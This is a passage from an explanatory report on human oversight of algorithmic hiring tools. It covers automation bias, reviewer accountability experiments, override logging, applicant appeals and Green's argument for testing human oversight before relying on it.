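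Forced reflection does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of forcing reflection failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For hiring, this favours linking each score to the relevant line of the résumé over giving written reasons. Written reasons made MIT Solve's screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions.

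Langer (2020) tested whether the timing of automated advice matters in personnel selection. In five rounds of a selection task, 122 participants received an automated ranking either before reading about the applicants, after reading about them, or not at all. Those who received it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, but this does not show that they chose better applicants.

Shuffling the files is another easy way to weaken the algorithm's influence, since people favour candidates near the top of a list. If several managers read the same 20 files, each can have a different order, so that no applicant always comes last. None of the experiments described here tested shuffling directly, and it suits only lists that people read to the end. If a manager reads 30 of 1,000 shuffled files, the best applicant has a 3 per cent chance of being among them, probably much less than with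 the algorithm's ranking.

The evidence on holding reviewers accountable is mixed. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), summarised by Kupfer and colleagues, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

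In a hiring task, Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people, mostly psychology students, choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Some participants read a warning that similar systems made errors. Others read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it.

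In the first task, the warned group opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 for participants who got neither message. The message about responsibility did not clearly change how much participants checked. Neither message led to better choices, but every group already chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so there was little room to improve. The warned group also rated its own decisions more highly, so a warning might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

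People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, whatever message they had read. Practice may encourage checking more effectively than a message. In process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. An employer could train staff on practice files that the algorithm has misjudged. There is only weak evidence for the other intervention tested in a hiring task, a bias test that Wilson and colleagues gave participants before screening.

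### After the choice

Employers can log every override, but the override rate alone does not show how well reviewers oversee the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm flags 100 applicants for rejection, ten of them wrongly. One reviewer reinstates exactly those ten, while another reinstates ten unsuitable applicants and rejects all ten suitable ones. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent. A rate of zero could mean that a reviewer opened no files or that the algorithm made no mistakes.

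Green (2021) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. This gives organisations a reason to encourage disagreement whether or not it improves decisions. Hoffman and colleagues found that more exceptions to job tests were associated with worse hires, which suggests that encouraging disagreement could make decisions worse.

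A useful log would record how many wrong recommendations reviewers corrected and how many right ones they overturned. To count these, the employer needs some files with known answers, such as past applications that a panel has judged without seeing the scores. It can mix these files into the reviewers' normal work.

The log should also show who benefits from overrides. EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that professionals in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues departed from the AI's advice in line with their own discriminatory preferences, such as favoring nationalities they believed were more reliable.

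According to Green, some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval each time someone overrides the algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the algorithm easier than overriding it. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that difference.

Telling applicants about the filter and letting them appeal can bring in information that no reviewer has. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the dashboard underrated one applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". An applicant who learned that the software had found no degree could correct the error in one sentence. Applicant 412 could explain an unusual job title, but only if the notice states what the filter concluded and arrives before somebody else gets the job.

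Green doubts that appeals offer much protection, because they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many will not know how to appeal, and those who do may face a slow process and a reviewer who is bad at judging the algorithm. Appeals therefore work better alongside reviews of randomly sampled decisions, which also cover applicants who never appeal.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

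Green objects more broadly to safeguards that depend on a human reviewer. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably correct the algorithms, and that most research contradicts this.

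If that assumption is wrong, a reviewer can make a faulty tool seem safe. Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which had an algorithm for assessing job seekers and promoted it as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. An organisation that argues this way can take credit for the software's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

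Green also argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only because people will often override it, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The same applies to employers. A company with a rule that automatically rejects older applicants, as the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup had, should remove the rule rather than hire someone to review its results.

Removing the reviewer would not necessarily help, because a flag for rejection would then become a hard filter. Some human involvement also appears useful. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, for example, Jobindex's recruiters came closer to gender parity than the algorithm alone.

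Green proposes testing human oversight before relying on it, and presuming that it does not work until an agency shows that it does. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, through experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results.

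*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests how to run such a test for recruitment. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with the AI's prediction, or with both the prediction and linked evidence. They would measure how long reviewers took, how often they corrected the AI and how serious the remaining errors were. A small trial would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted mistakes, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 74 per cent.

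Private employers usually have no elected body to approve their plans, but a works council, which represents a company's employees, could partly fill that role. Adensamer and colleagues developed guidelines for employers and works councils, and a digital tool called Vera that shows who is responsible for each part of an automated process and which tasks have nobody responsible for them. They also warn that organisations often expect staff to decide faster once software supports them. An employer should test its reviewers at the speed their job will demand, because someone who catches most mistakes with 10 minutes per file may catch very few with 12 seconds.
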